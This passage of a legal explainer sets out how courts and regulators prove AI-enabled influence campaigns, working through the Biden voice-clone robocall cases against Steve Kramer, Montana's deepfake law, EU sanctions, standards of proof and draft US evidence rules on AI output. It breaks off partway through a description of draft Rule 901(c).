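# Evidentiary standards for proving AI-enabled influence in courts and regulators

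## What has to be proved, and to whom

An influence campaign is an organised effort to change what a public believes or does, and its organisers often hide their identity or methods. Such campaigns existed long before computers, but generative AI has made parts of the work cheap. Software can copy a person's voice from a short recording, produce a realistic video of an invented event, or write and post under hundreds of names. Politicians and governments now accuse rivals and foreign states of using these tools, and some accusations reach an adjudicator, meaning a court, election tribunal, regulator or sanctions authority that makes binding findings of fact. Evidentiary standards are the rules for what evidence an adjudicator may consider and how sure it must be before it finds an accusation true.

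### One accusation, four claims

Suppose that in the week before a national vote, 400 accounts on a video platform post short clips in which a candidate seems to say, in her own voice, that she will cut state pensions. She never said it. Her campaign tells reporters that a foreign government is using AI to steal the election and asks the authorities to step in before polling day.

The campaign has made four claims at once, and an adjudicator would have to take them one at a time:

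1. The AI claim: AI made the clips, or AI ran the accounts that posted them.
2. The coordination claim: the accounts acted together under false identities, which platforms call coordinated inauthentic behaviour.
3. The attribution claim: a particular person, firm or state ran the accounts (the operator), or ordered or paid for them (the sponsor).
4. The consequence claim: the law attaches a result to these facts, because somebody committed an offence or breached a duty, or because the clips affected the vote.

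Analysts divide influence operations in a similar way. The ABCDE framework, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2020), breaks an operation down into actors, behaviour, content, degree and effect, where "degree" covers how far the material spread and whom it reached. It has no category for whether anyone broke a legal rule, which an adjudicator has to decide but an analyst does not.

### Each claim can be true without the others

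American candidates now openly post AI videos of their opponents. In August 2026 Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted a video on his own X account in which his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, appeared to say that she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reports that Cooke's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter and that Van Orden responded with an AI-generated duck. The use of AI and Van Orden's responsibility are both clear, and nobody used a false identity. The remaining question is whether any law forbids the video, which depends on the state. About 31 US states regulate political deepfakes, while North Carolina has no law against AI in campaign ads. In Texas, the opponent of Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick filed a criminal complaint over an AI attack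 ad. The two sides disagree about whether the state's 30-day ban counts back from election day or from the start of early voting, and whether the ad was obvious parody.

A statute may also fail when challenged. A Montana political committee used synthetic media to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers, and three candidates complained to the state. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, an entry in a tracker of lawsuits against AI laws, a federal judge ruled on 16 September 2026 that the Montana deepfake law restricts speech by content and viewpoint and is not drawn narrowly enough. The order protects only the committee and its treasurer. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reported that Montana could not stop their AI ads in the 2026 election.

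The coordination claim can also be true when the AI claim is false. If a gifted impressionist recorded the pension clips and a marketing firm paid 400 people to post them under invented names, the network would be fake even though the voice was human. Fabrication doesn't require AI. *L'appréhension judiciaire de la lutte contre les manipulations de l'information* (2026), from the French Ministère de la Justice, recalls that in 2000 a court in Nanterre convicted a journalist who had hired extras to act out an attack on police officers. Conversely, if 400 real supporters of a rival each came across an AI clip and shared it under their own names, the AI claim would be true but the coordination claim would be false.

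Attribution can also be enough on its own. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) sanctioned twelve people and two entities over Russia's "destabilising activities". The entry for John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Russia, includes fake news websites and AI-generated deepfakes. The entries for Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel, and Xavier Moreau, a French businessman, include no AI or fake accounts; the Council sanctioned them for acting as mouthpieces for pro-Russian propaganda. All three meet the same legal test, which is being responsible for or supporting, through information manipulation, Russian government policies that undermine stability. Dougan's deepfakes are a supporting detail, and the same test would apply if he had made the videos with a camera.

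The consequence claim often fails even when every other claim succeeds. EU DisinfoLab's (2023) factsheet on the EU's definition of foreign information manipulation explains that it is a pattern of behaviour that is "mostly non-illegal", which makes it hard to counter with existing law. Proving an effect on the vote is a separate problem. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled the 2016 presidential run-off because of faults in the postal count and because partial results had spread on social media before the last polling station closed. The case involved neither AI nor a secret network. *The integrity of the democratic process and judicial control*, a speech by the Austrian constitutional judge Grabenwarter (2026), notes that the European Court of Human Rights treats the impact of outside influence campaigns as considerably harder to establish than irregularities in voting or counting.

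One case shows that the four claims can succeed or fail separately. On 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary, 9,581 phone calls used a cloned voice of President Biden to tell Democrats to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging them. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), fined him $6 million for sending the calls under somebody else's number (*Forfeiture Order*, 2024). In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 criminal counts of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). In November 2025 a federal court ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters. Kramer has refused to pay either sum, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

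The three results do not strictly contradict one another, since each adjudicator applied its own statutes. The evidence was also not tested equally in each case. Kramer never replied in substance to the FCC's proposed fine and never appeared in the civil suit, so the civil court took the allegations as conceded. Only the jury heard his defense, which was that he meant the calls as a warning about AI. Kramer certainly ran the operation, but no adjudicator has found that he had a sponsor. He had earlier worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but the Phillips campaign denied any part in the scheme.

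### AI content, AI-run accounts and ranking algorithms

Public debate tends to use "AI" for three different things. AI-made content is a clip, image or text that a generative system produced or altered. An AI-run account uses software to write posts, pick whom to answer or decide when to publish, with little or no human supervision. A ranking algorithm is the platform's own system for choosing what each user sees next, and it sorts everyone's posts, whether honest or dishonest.

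In the 400-account case, each could be present without the others. People could upload the cloned clips by hand. Software could run all 400 accounts and post only genuine footage, cut to mislead. The ranking algorithm might push the clips to two million viewers because the operator gamed it with fake likes, or because viewers kept watching. Evidence on one of these points does little to prove the others. Even conclusive proof that AI cloned the voice does not show who or what ran the accounts, and a sudden jump in views does not show that AI made anything.

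In the impact study for a bill on foreign interference, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (2026), the French government describes viral platforms, automated posting, influencers and AI-made content together as one growing threat. The bill's legal test is much narrower. It depends on whether the content is plainly false or misleading and how it spreads, not on whether AI made it.

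### Who decides, what they can order, and how fast

Criminal courts can impose prison terms and fines. In France, the maximum is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine for diverting votes with false news, and seven years and €100,000 for supplying certain false information in the service of a foreign power. Verdicts tend to come long after the vote, and Kramer's came almost 17 months later.

Civil courts can award damages and issue injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. The New Hampshire suit over the Biden calls ran until November 2025, while a special French procedure gives a Paris judge 48 hours to rule on false election content.

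Election courts can annul a result and order a new vote. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, says in its *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts* that they should do this only in very exceptional circumstances. They must decide in the weeks between polling day and the winner taking office. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election only days after validating the first round.

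Communications and platform regulators can fine the people who send messages, the companies that carry them and the platforms that host them. The FCC proposed Kramer's fine after four months and imposed it after eight. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover and has no legal deadline for closing a case.

Sanctions authorities can freeze a person's assets and bar them from entering a country, and they choose when to do so. They act under an EU regime that dates from October 2024 (EEAS, *Russian hybrid threats*). A listing takes effect at once, and the person listed can go to the EU courts only afterwards.

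For a candidate with a week left, the French 48-hour judge is the most useful of these. The judge can order hosts, platforms and internet providers to take the clips down or delist a site, whereas an ordinary urgent application can take several weeks, according to the impact study in the Sénat bill. But the test is demanding. The candidate must show that the clips are manifestly false and manifestly threaten the vote, and that their spread is deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated, for instance because someone paid third parties or used bots to push them. She does not have to show that AI made the clips or name anyone. But if the 400 accounts belong to real enthusiasts, her request fails, even if an expert proves that the voice is synthetic. It could also fail if hardly anyone watched, since a judge can measure "massive" by the audience. In 2019 the Paris court rejected a request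 because it found that a minister's tweet about an attack on a hospital exaggerated real events and so was not manifestly untrue.

What the accuser has to show therefore changes with the legal route.

| Legal route | Must show AI? | Must show how the accounts or posts spread? | Must name someone? | What else must the accuser show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US caller ID statute | No | No | Yes, whoever caused the calls | Misleading caller ID, and intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully gain |
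| Texas deepfake law | Yes | No | Yes, the advertiser | Ad ran within 30 days of the election, with intent to influence it |
| French 48-hour order | No | Yes: deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated | No | Manifest falsity and a manifest risk to the vote |
| French offence of diverting votes | No | No | Yes, the defendant | False news or other fraud that diverted votes or kept voters at home |
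| EU sanctions over Russian activities | No | No | Yes, with a link to Russian government policy | Part in, or support for, conduct such as information manipulation |

Only the Texas law depends on whether AI was used. This is easy to miss because the AI part of an accusation usually gets the headlines, so a campaign may spend its time and money proving the voice is fake when the judge doesn't need to decide that.

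### The vocabulary of evidence

Admissibility determines whether an adjudicator may consider an item of evidence, and weight is how much that item counts once admitted. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) in the civil case against Kramer illustrates both. The magistrate judge cited the rule that a criminal acquittal is generally inadmissible in a civil case over the same events, because it shows only that the prosecution failed to prove its case. The judge did consider the FCC's findings and gave them considerable weight as "persuasive evidence" that Kramer had acted knowingly.

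The burden of proof decides which side loses if nobody can establish a fact. It normally lies on the accuser, so if experts cannot agree whether the pension clips are synthetic, a claim that depends on the use of AI fails. The accuser may also have to prove a state of mind. Under France's 1881 press law, a prosecutor who charges someone with spreading false news must prove bad faith as well as falsity, although a court may infer bad faith if the person must have found the story implausible.

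The standard of proof is how sure the adjudicator must be. A US criminal jury must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt, while most civil claims need only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the fact is more likely than not. Kramer's acquittal did not block the voters' suit because the civil standard is lower and because the voters sued under different statutes. Lawyers and judges, including the New Hampshire court, often say "burden" when they mean "standard".

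Several kinds of evidence can go towards the four claims:

- AI detectors are programs that estimate from a clip's own features whether AI made or altered it.
- Watermarks are hidden signals that an AI system puts into its output so that someone can recognise it later.
- Provenance records are signed data attached to a file, stating where it came from and how people edited it.
- Platform records cover what the platform knows about its accounts, such as sign-up details, login addresses and posting times.
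- Developer records are an AI company's own logs of accounts, prompts and outputs.
- Attribution evidence ties the accounts to people, through payments, messages, shared equipment or witnesses.
- Closed evidence, usually intelligence, is material that the adjudicator sees and the affected party does not, or sees only in summary.

The FCC had several of these against Kramer. An audio-security company, Pindrop, concluded that the voice had been generated with software from the voice-cloning firm ElevenLabs. An industry group traced the calls to a carrier, Lingo Telecom; Lingo pointed to a second company, which pointed to a third, whose client was Kramer. His emails contained the script and specified which caller number to use. Payment records showed that his father had sent $150 to the street magician who made the recording. Kramer told investigators in an interview that he had written the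 script himself and picked the number deliberately. Most of this was ordinary paperwork that the FCC could subpoena from companies and people within its reach. An investigator of the 400 accounts has no chain of phone companies to follow and no confession, and depends on records that a platform, and perhaps an AI company, would first have to hand over.

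## How sure an adjudicator must be

Suppose the investigator of the 400 accounts does obtain the records. They might persuade a judge to sign a warrant for the network's web domains and still be far too weak to convict the person who ran it, because a conviction requires more certainty than a warrant.

### The thresholds

| Standard | What the adjudicator must conclude | Main forums | Agreed number |
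|---|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | There is a fair probability of a link to a crime | US judges deciding on search and seizure warrants | None |
| Sufficiently solid factual basis | Evidence supports at least one reason that justifies the sanction by itself | EU courts reviewing sanctions listings | None |
| Balance of probabilities (in the US, preponderance of the evidence) | The fact is more likely than not | Most civil suits and most US regulators | Above 50% |
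| Clear and convincing evidence | The fact is highly probable | US defamation suits by public figures, many fraud claims, some state election contests | None |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains about any element of the offence | Criminal trials; English election courts when a petitioner alleges corrupt or illegal practices | None |

The balance of probabilities is the only standard with a numerical threshold. The party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more than 50% likely, so it loses an exact tie. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed in *In re B* (2008) that a serious accusation does not raise this threshold, although a judge may consider how unlikely the alleged event was to begin with. A claimant who blames a foreign government for the 400 accounts therefore faces the same threshold as one who blames a marketing firm.

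Probable cause is a lower standard. The US Supreme Court held in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that it can't be expressed as a percentage, and a judge can find it even when the suspicion is less likely to be true than false. The judge usually hears only from the government. When American authorities seize the domains of a fake news network, they have shown a fair probability that the domains are connected to a crime. They have not yet proved, in a proceeding where both sides were heard, who ran the network.

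American courts reserve the "clear and convincing evidence" standard for civil cases in which a wrong finding would do unusual damage. A candidate who sues for defamation over a cloned-voice clip must prove to this standard that the publisher knew the clip was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Kari Lake failed to meet the same standard when she contested the result of Arizona's 2022 election for governor.

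In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. In 2025 a US appeals court reversed Douglass Mackey's conviction over fake vote-by-text posts because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. American judges generally refuse to give juries a percentage for reasonable doubt, and they disagree on what it would be. For *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein polled his colleagues on the federal bench in Brooklyn. Those who gave figures put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 76% to 95%, and clear and convincing evidence at 60% to 75%. Judges and jurors in French criminal courts don't use these graded standards, and instead ask themselves whether they have an *intime conviction*, a deep personal certainty.

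One case can involve more than one threshold. In 2015 an English election court voided Lutfur Rahman's election as mayor of Tower Hamlets in London. The petitioners had to prove corrupt and illegal practices beyond reasonable doubt. The statute sets a lower threshold for whether widespread misconduct affected the result, which is usually the hardest claim to prove. It requires only that such an effect may reasonably be supposed.

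In EU sanctions cases, the reasons for listing a person must have a "sufficiently solid" basis, a standard set by the Court of Justice's 2013 *Kadi II* judgment. The authority that imposed the sanction has to support its reasons, and the listed person does not have to disprove them. Judges accept a set of specific and consistent indications in place of direct proof. They have not said whether "sufficiently solid" means more likely than not, so a listed person cannot tell how close the evidence came to falling short.

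### Three likely claims, one unlikely case

Imagine a judge who thinks it 70% likely that AI made the pension clips, 70% likely that the 400 accounts were a coordinated fake network and 70% likely that a certain marketing firm ran them. The candidate is suing the firm under a law that requires all three. Assume that the claims are independent, so that learning that one is true tells the judge nothing about the others. The chance that all three are true is then

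0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%.

Each claim comfortably passes the civil threshold, yet the odds are about two to one that at least one is false. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made famous in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). For all three claims to have a 50% chance of being true together, each would need a probability of about 79%, or about 84% if there were four claims.

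Courts mostly don't multiply the probabilities of separate elements. An American judge typically tells a civil jury that the plaintiff must prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, and the jury works through the elements one at a time. Lord Hoffmann justified this approach in *In re B* by saying that a fact either happened or did not, and that in law "the only values are 0 and 1". Once a judge finds it 70% likely that the clips are synthetic, the judge treats that as settled and goes on to the accounts. The remaining 30% of doubt drops out of the calculation, and the candidate wins.

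There are decent reasons for putting up with this. The most practical is that claims in a real case are rarely independent. The general formula is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B),

and a single document can push the later terms close to 1. If somebody leaks a contract in which the firm agrees to clone the voice and post the clips through 400 invented people, then doubt about all three claims is really doubt about whether the contract is genuine. The chance that all three hold could then be close to 70%. Without knowing how the claims depend on each other, all that follows from three figures of 70% is that the joint probability lies between 10% and 70%.

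Multiplying the probabilities of the elements would also make results depend on how many elements a legislature writes into a law. If each element is 80% probable and independent of the others, a claim with three elements would come out at 51% and succeed, while a claim over the same conduct under a statute with five elements would come out at 33% and fail.

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue instead that juries do not and should not attach a probability to each element. On their account, jurors compare each side's whole story and choose the more plausible one. The arithmetic gives this some support. Three claims that may each be true or false make eight possible combinations. If the claims are independent and each is 70% likely, the candidate's version, in which all three are true, is the most likely combination at 34%. The next most likely versions have about a 15%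 chance each.

But the firm doesn't need a rival account. It wins if any one of the three claims is false, and a firm that had nothing to do with the accounts may have no idea who did. Asking it for a rival account shifts part of the burden of proof onto it. This matters more in influence cases than in traffic accident cases, where both drivers were there. A judge who gives written reasons can reduce the risk by making a separate finding on each claim and then asking whether the whole account is still more likely than not.

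The problem reverses when a rule requires only one of several grounds. If a sanctions listing rests on three independent allegations, each 40% likely, there is a 78% chance that at least one is true (1 − 0.6³), but no single allegation is more likely true than false. Because EU judges look for one reason with solid support, several weak allegations shouldn't be enough to uphold the listing, however likely it is that at least one is true.

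In criminal trials the prosecution must prove every element of the offense, which helps the defendant. A prosecutor with overwhelming evidence that AI made a recording and that the accused commissioned it can still lose by failing to prove another element.

### How investigators proved the Biden robocall

That is roughly what happened with the New Hampshire calls, which were traced quickly. Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic chair whose number the calls displayed, reported them to the state attorney general the next morning. Kramer told the magician who made the recording that the calls couldn't be traced because he had faked the caller ID. He was wrong, because a false number on the recipient's screen doesn't alter phone companies' records of who passed them each call. By 31 January 2024 the industry's traceback group had named Lingo as the first carrier. According to the FCC, a subpoena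 response dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls, identified Kramer as the client. He took responsibility in public almost three weeks later.

The FCC's finding that the voice was cloned would have been just as secure without software that detects synthetic speech. Pindrop's analysis pointed to ElevenLabs, but the FCC took that conclusion from Pindrop's website and had better evidence. Kramer emailed the script to the magician at 8:57 on the morning of 20 January, and the magician had sent back two versions of the fake voice by 10:13. The magician told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs, the White House confirmed that Biden had not recorded the message, and Kramer described the commission to investigators in a recorded interview.

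Kramer admitted almost everything about the operation, including that he wanted a New Hampshire number because people would be more likely to answer it. He understated its scale, whether by mistake or on purpose, speaking of 5,000 recipients when the calling company's records showed about twice as many calls. He denied having a sponsor. He also denied breaking the law, and told the jury that he had not meant to influence an election because he did not consider the primary a real one, as Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* reported.

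At trial, prosecutors used his conduct after the calls to argue that he knew they were wrong. He had paid through his father's account and invented a client's name in an email to one of the calling companies, and he did not contact the authorities until the magician had identified him. The FCC had also collected a text message to the magician that read "shhhhhhh" and included a link to the first news coverage.

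### What each forum had to decide

The caller ID statute required the FCC to find only one of the wrongful intentions it lists. The FCC found that Kramer had two, to defraud voters and to cause harm. Fraud normally requires a victim who relied on the lie, but this statute requires only the intention, so the FCC did not have to show that any voter stayed home. Harm to Sullivan, whose phone filled with calls from confused strangers, could also count.

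One piece of the evidence on harm was ambiguous. Kramer had told investigators that he used Sullivan's number because he knew she "would blow it up". The FCC cited the remark as a sign that he expected people to pester her with return calls. At the criminal trial, Sullivan testified that Kramer had told her he chose her because she would alert the police and the press. She didn't believe him, but that explanation fits his claim that he wanted to raise an alarm. The FCC never had to choose between the two readings because Kramer did not contest the proposed fine.

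Lingo's case also ended without a contest. In May 2024 the FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million for breaking its rules on verifying caller ID. In August Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

The criminal case was the only one in which the parties seriously contested the evidence. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) had announced 13 felony and 13 misdemeanor charges across four counties, one pair for each of 13 voters. Eleven pairs went to trial in Belknap County in June 2025. Prosecutors had to prove for each felony that Kramer used deceptive or misleading means to try to prevent or deter someone from voting, and for each misdemeanor that he falsely represented himself as a candidate, personally or through someone else.

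The defence accepted the use of AI and the attribution, but argued that the case did not meet other terms of the statutes. The Democratic National Committee had refused to sanction the January primary and Biden had not put his name on the ballot, so the lawyers argued that the primary was a straw poll outside the voter suppression law. They also said that Biden was not a declared candidate whom anyone could impersonate, that the recording never gave his name, and that the message did not tell anyone not to vote. *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (Ramer, 2025, Associated Press) reports that the first half-dozen prosecution witnesses contradicted that last argument. One of them, a retired lawyer who had received the call, asked, "How else would one take it?"

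Before the trial, the prosecution tried to exclude the straw-poll argument. Judge Elizabeth Leonard allowed it because the party's decision and Kramer's understanding of it were relevant to his motive and intent. She agreed to tell jurors that the state had held a presidential primary as the law defines it, but they were free to reject that. In American civil trials, a judge who formally accepts such a fact normally tells the jury to treat it as settled, whereas a criminal jury can decide for itself.

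Juries give no reasons, so nobody can be sure which element failed when this one acquitted Kramer. In *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), Ramer wrote that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence about the primary and Biden's candidacy. That is the most natural reading, since those two arguments together answer both sets of charges. Some jurors may instead have accepted that the primary was real but doubted that Kramer meant to keep anyone from voting. Jurors can't plausibly have doubted that the voice was fake or that Kramer was behind it, since he had told them so himself.

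The civil suit reached a different result on the same facts, but it is weak evidence of the lower standard's effect because Kramer stayed away, leaving the court with no defence to weigh. He later explained to the Associated Press that he had "already" won an acquittal, according to the Insurance Journal version of the story. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire even left open whether private citizens can sue under the section of the Voting Rights Act that the plaintiffs relied on. The magistrate judge assumed that they could, as no one was left in the case to argue otherwise.

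The three voters had all realised the call was fake, and they all voted, but they still won. An attempt to intimidate or coerce is enough under the Voting Rights Act, and their other claims concerned how Kramer made and labelled the calls. The court awarded each voter $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under state election law, then tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. Judge Steven McAuliffe adopted the recommendation, The Center Square reported. The three companies that carried the calls had already settled, according to Free Speech For People, which helped bring the case.

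### What the $6 million fine is worth

The FCC calculated the fine by checking 3,000 of the 9,581 calls, charging $1,000 for each one checked, and doubling the total because the conduct was deliberate and harmful. Kramer refuses to pay, and the Justice Department appears not to have sued him for the money.

In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), decided on 4 June, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure for imposing fines without a jury by eight votes to one, reasoning that an FCC fine of this kind creates no obligation to pay. The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. The companies paid and then argued that the procedure violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in civil suits over money.

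Chief Justice Roberts noted that the FCC cannot seize or place a lien on property, charge interest on an unpaid fine, or hold the unpaid order against the company in later proceedings. To get the money, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury, "as if the Commission never found any facts at all". Roberts contrasted this with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could take its penalties out of a person's wages. The Court had held in 2024 that the SEC could not impose such penalties for fraud without a jury.

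The FCC used the same procedure against Kramer. It released its order on 30 September 2024, so the Justice Department has until late September 2029 to sue. The FCC's conclusions would carry no weight at that trial, but the government could offer the jury the emails, payment records and recorded interview, and would need only a preponderance of the evidence. The straw-poll argument would also help Kramer less than it did in Belknap County, because a person can spoof Sullivan's number and intend to harm her whether or not the primary counted. But he could give the jury his own explanation of "blow it up".

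The decision makes it harder to justify treating an FCC order as proof, as the magistrate judge in Kramer's civil suit had done eight months earlier. The Supreme Court noted the government's concession that earlier FCC findings get no "special weight" even in the FCC's own later cases. It did not decide how much weight they carry when private plaintiffs rely on them. A defendant who appears in court to contest an FCC order now has a good argument that it amounts to an accusation by the agency that investigated him.

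Many companies had assumed that these fines were binding and will now weigh refusing to pay, the lawyer Michael Pryor wrote in a comment quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Companies Might Consider Nonpayment After Supreme Court Upheld FCC Fine Powers*. A carrier in Lingo's position might be less eager to settle for $1 million. But the Court also held that damage to reputation does not by itself trigger the right to a jury. The FCC can therefore publish a finding that a named person ran a deceptive AI campaign, and that finding can stand for years without being tested by a jury.

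### Montana's law on AI campaign ads

Montana's deepfake law failed at an earlier point, before anyone needed to weigh evidence about who had done what. The 2025 law covers AI content meant to deceive voters in the 60 days before an election, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). The political committee behind the flyers had not hidden its role, and its own lawsuit rested on its use of synthetic media. But its lawyers said the images weren't deepfakes, and a state senator who spoke to KTVQ described them as real photographs with pride flags and other details added.

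Chris Gallus, the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, wrote to the committee in April 2026 to say that he was investigating. According to HLLI, the law firm representing the committee, he reviewed the flyers, concluded that they "fall squarely" within the law's exemption for satire, and said he would dismiss the complaints. Judge Susan Watters held that his promise did not end the lawsuit, because the committee still had reason to fear enforcement against the ads it was planning for November.

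She then applied strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. It requires the state to show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to that interest. AI Challenge Watch records that she accepted protecting elections as a compelling interest, so the law failed only because it was not narrowly tailored. The ruling did not depend on whether AI made the images, so better evidence of that would not have helped.

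Watters granted a preliminary injunction, which has a modest standard of proof. The committee had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win. Montana can still defend the law at a full trial.

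## Rules for admitting digital and machine-made evidence

Watters ruled on a preliminary injunction, a stage at which American judges can rely on material they would exclude at trial. At trial, before the standard of proof comes into play, the party offering a clip, a chat log or a software report must satisfy the judge that the jury may consider it.

The hurdle applies mostly at trial. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in US federal courts, and many states have copied them. They do not apply when a judge issues a search warrant, and agencies such as the FCC have much more freedom. The FCC could therefore take Pindrop's conclusion about the cloned Biden voice from the company's website. If the Justice Department sues Kramer for the fine, it will probably have to call an expert to put that conclusion before a jury, or do without it. French criminal courts accept almost any kind of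 proof and then decide how much weight to give it.

### Authentication under Rule 901

Rule 901 requires the party offering an item to authenticate it by producing enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine. A judge who thinks a recording has a 40% chance of being genuine should still admit it if the evidence could persuade a reasonable jury.

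The authentication requirement is easy to satisfy. Someone who was in the room can testify that a recording matches what they heard, or someone who knows the speaker can identify the voice. Under Rule 902, some items need no witness to authenticate them, including newspapers and properly certified computer records.

The proof needed to authenticate an item depends on what its proponent claims it is. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), prosecutors offered a printout of a profile page from VK, a Russian social network, as the defendant's own page. It had his name and photograph, but an appeals court threw out the conviction because nothing showed that he had created it. Prosecutors could have authenticated the printout if they had claimed only that the page existed on VK.

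The candidate in the pension case should have little trouble satisfying Rule 901 if she offers the clips as fakes. She needs to show only that the 400 accounts posted these clips, which the platform's certified records can establish. Authentication is harder when someone offers a disputed recording as genuine. For example, if she sues a website for defamation, the website may play the clip in its defense as a true recording of her words.

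### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

If a party hires an expert to testify that AI made a voice, the expert's method has to pass a stricter test. Under Rule 702, the party must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The judge, not the jury, decides whether the party has shown this.

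The test grew out of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court listed five things that a judge may consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has;
- whether other specialists have reviewed it in published work;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how people use it;
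- whether the relevant field generally accepts it.

No single factor is decisive, and a judge can consider others. Some state courts, including New York's, still rely on general acceptance alone, so an expert might be allowed to testify in one court but not in another. The error rate is the difficult factor for AI detectors, because a rate measured on clips from one generator may not hold for clips from a newer one.

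### Draft Rule 707: machine output without an expert

Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, distinguish evidence that everyone agrees AI produced from evidence that one side offers as genuine and the other suspects is a deepfake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, has worked on both kinds since 2023 and has a draft rule for each. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), sets out both drafts as of May 2026 in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

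Draft Rule 707 deals with acknowledged AI output. Suppose a campaign volunteer uploads a pension clip to a detection website and prints out the result, "96% likely AI". Rule 702 would apply if an expert relied on that figure, but it is unclear whether it applies if the volunteer simply submits the printout. The nearest existing provision, Rule 901(b)(9), calls for evidence that a system "produces an accurate result", but only to Rule 901's easy standard. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, recounts that the law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing that provision.

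Under the draft, the volunteer's printout would have to meet the same reliability requirements as an expert's opinion. The campaign would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer, although in "exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The campaign would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The accompanying note suggests that judges check whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, unless an expert can point to validation studies showing a low error rate.

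The draft could matter even more for the accounts than for the clips. At the committee's May meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, distinguished software that copies a phone's contents from software that analyses the copy to infer who is connected to whom. A platform's list of login times for the 400 accounts resembles the copy, while a program's conclusion that one operator controls all 400 resembles the analysis, and the draft would require proof that that conclusion is reliable.

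Of the 59 written public comments that arrived by the February 2026 deadline, 3 supported the published version of Rule 707 outright, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. The Justice Department said it would rather have no Rule 707, because parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts. Owens replied that federal defenders were already seeing such evidence. Some critics feared that the rule would make it easier to offer AI evidence without an expert, so the revised draft normally requires one.

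### The liar's dividend

As more people learn that AI can fake a recording, it becomes easier to deny a real one. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. A person caught on tape can say "that's AI", and the accuser has to spend money proving the recording is real.

Tesla tried something close to this in *Huang v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The plaintiffs asked the company to admit that a video of Elon Musk talking about the safety of its Autopilot system was authentic. Tesla refused, arguing that Musk's fame made him a target for deepfakes. It did not claim that anyone had faked the video, only that it could not vouch for it. Thomson Reuters reported that the judge called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people disown whatever they say in public, and tentatively ordered that the plaintiffs could question Musk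 for three hours. The case later settled.

American judges have some ways to counter vague claims of this sort. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defendant had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. In 2021 a New York federal court set aside a verdict after a defence lawyer told jurors, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

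But courts have not handled specific accusations of fakery the same way. Furman's committee discussed a New York appeal in which the majority excluded a video as an insufficiently authenticated deepfake, while the dissent complained that the proponent now had to disprove fakery in every case. In Virginia, a federal court admitted a video based on a witness's word despite a credible deepfake challenge. Audrey Mitchell, then a law student at Berkeley, called the few existing rulings "staggeringly inconsistent".

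### Draft Rule 901(c), step by step

The committee's second draft would add a special procedure for claims that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part:

1. The challenger gives notice before trial, unless the judge excuses it.
2. The challenger presents evidence sufficient to support a finding that AI fabricated the item. Saying "deepfake" is not enough.
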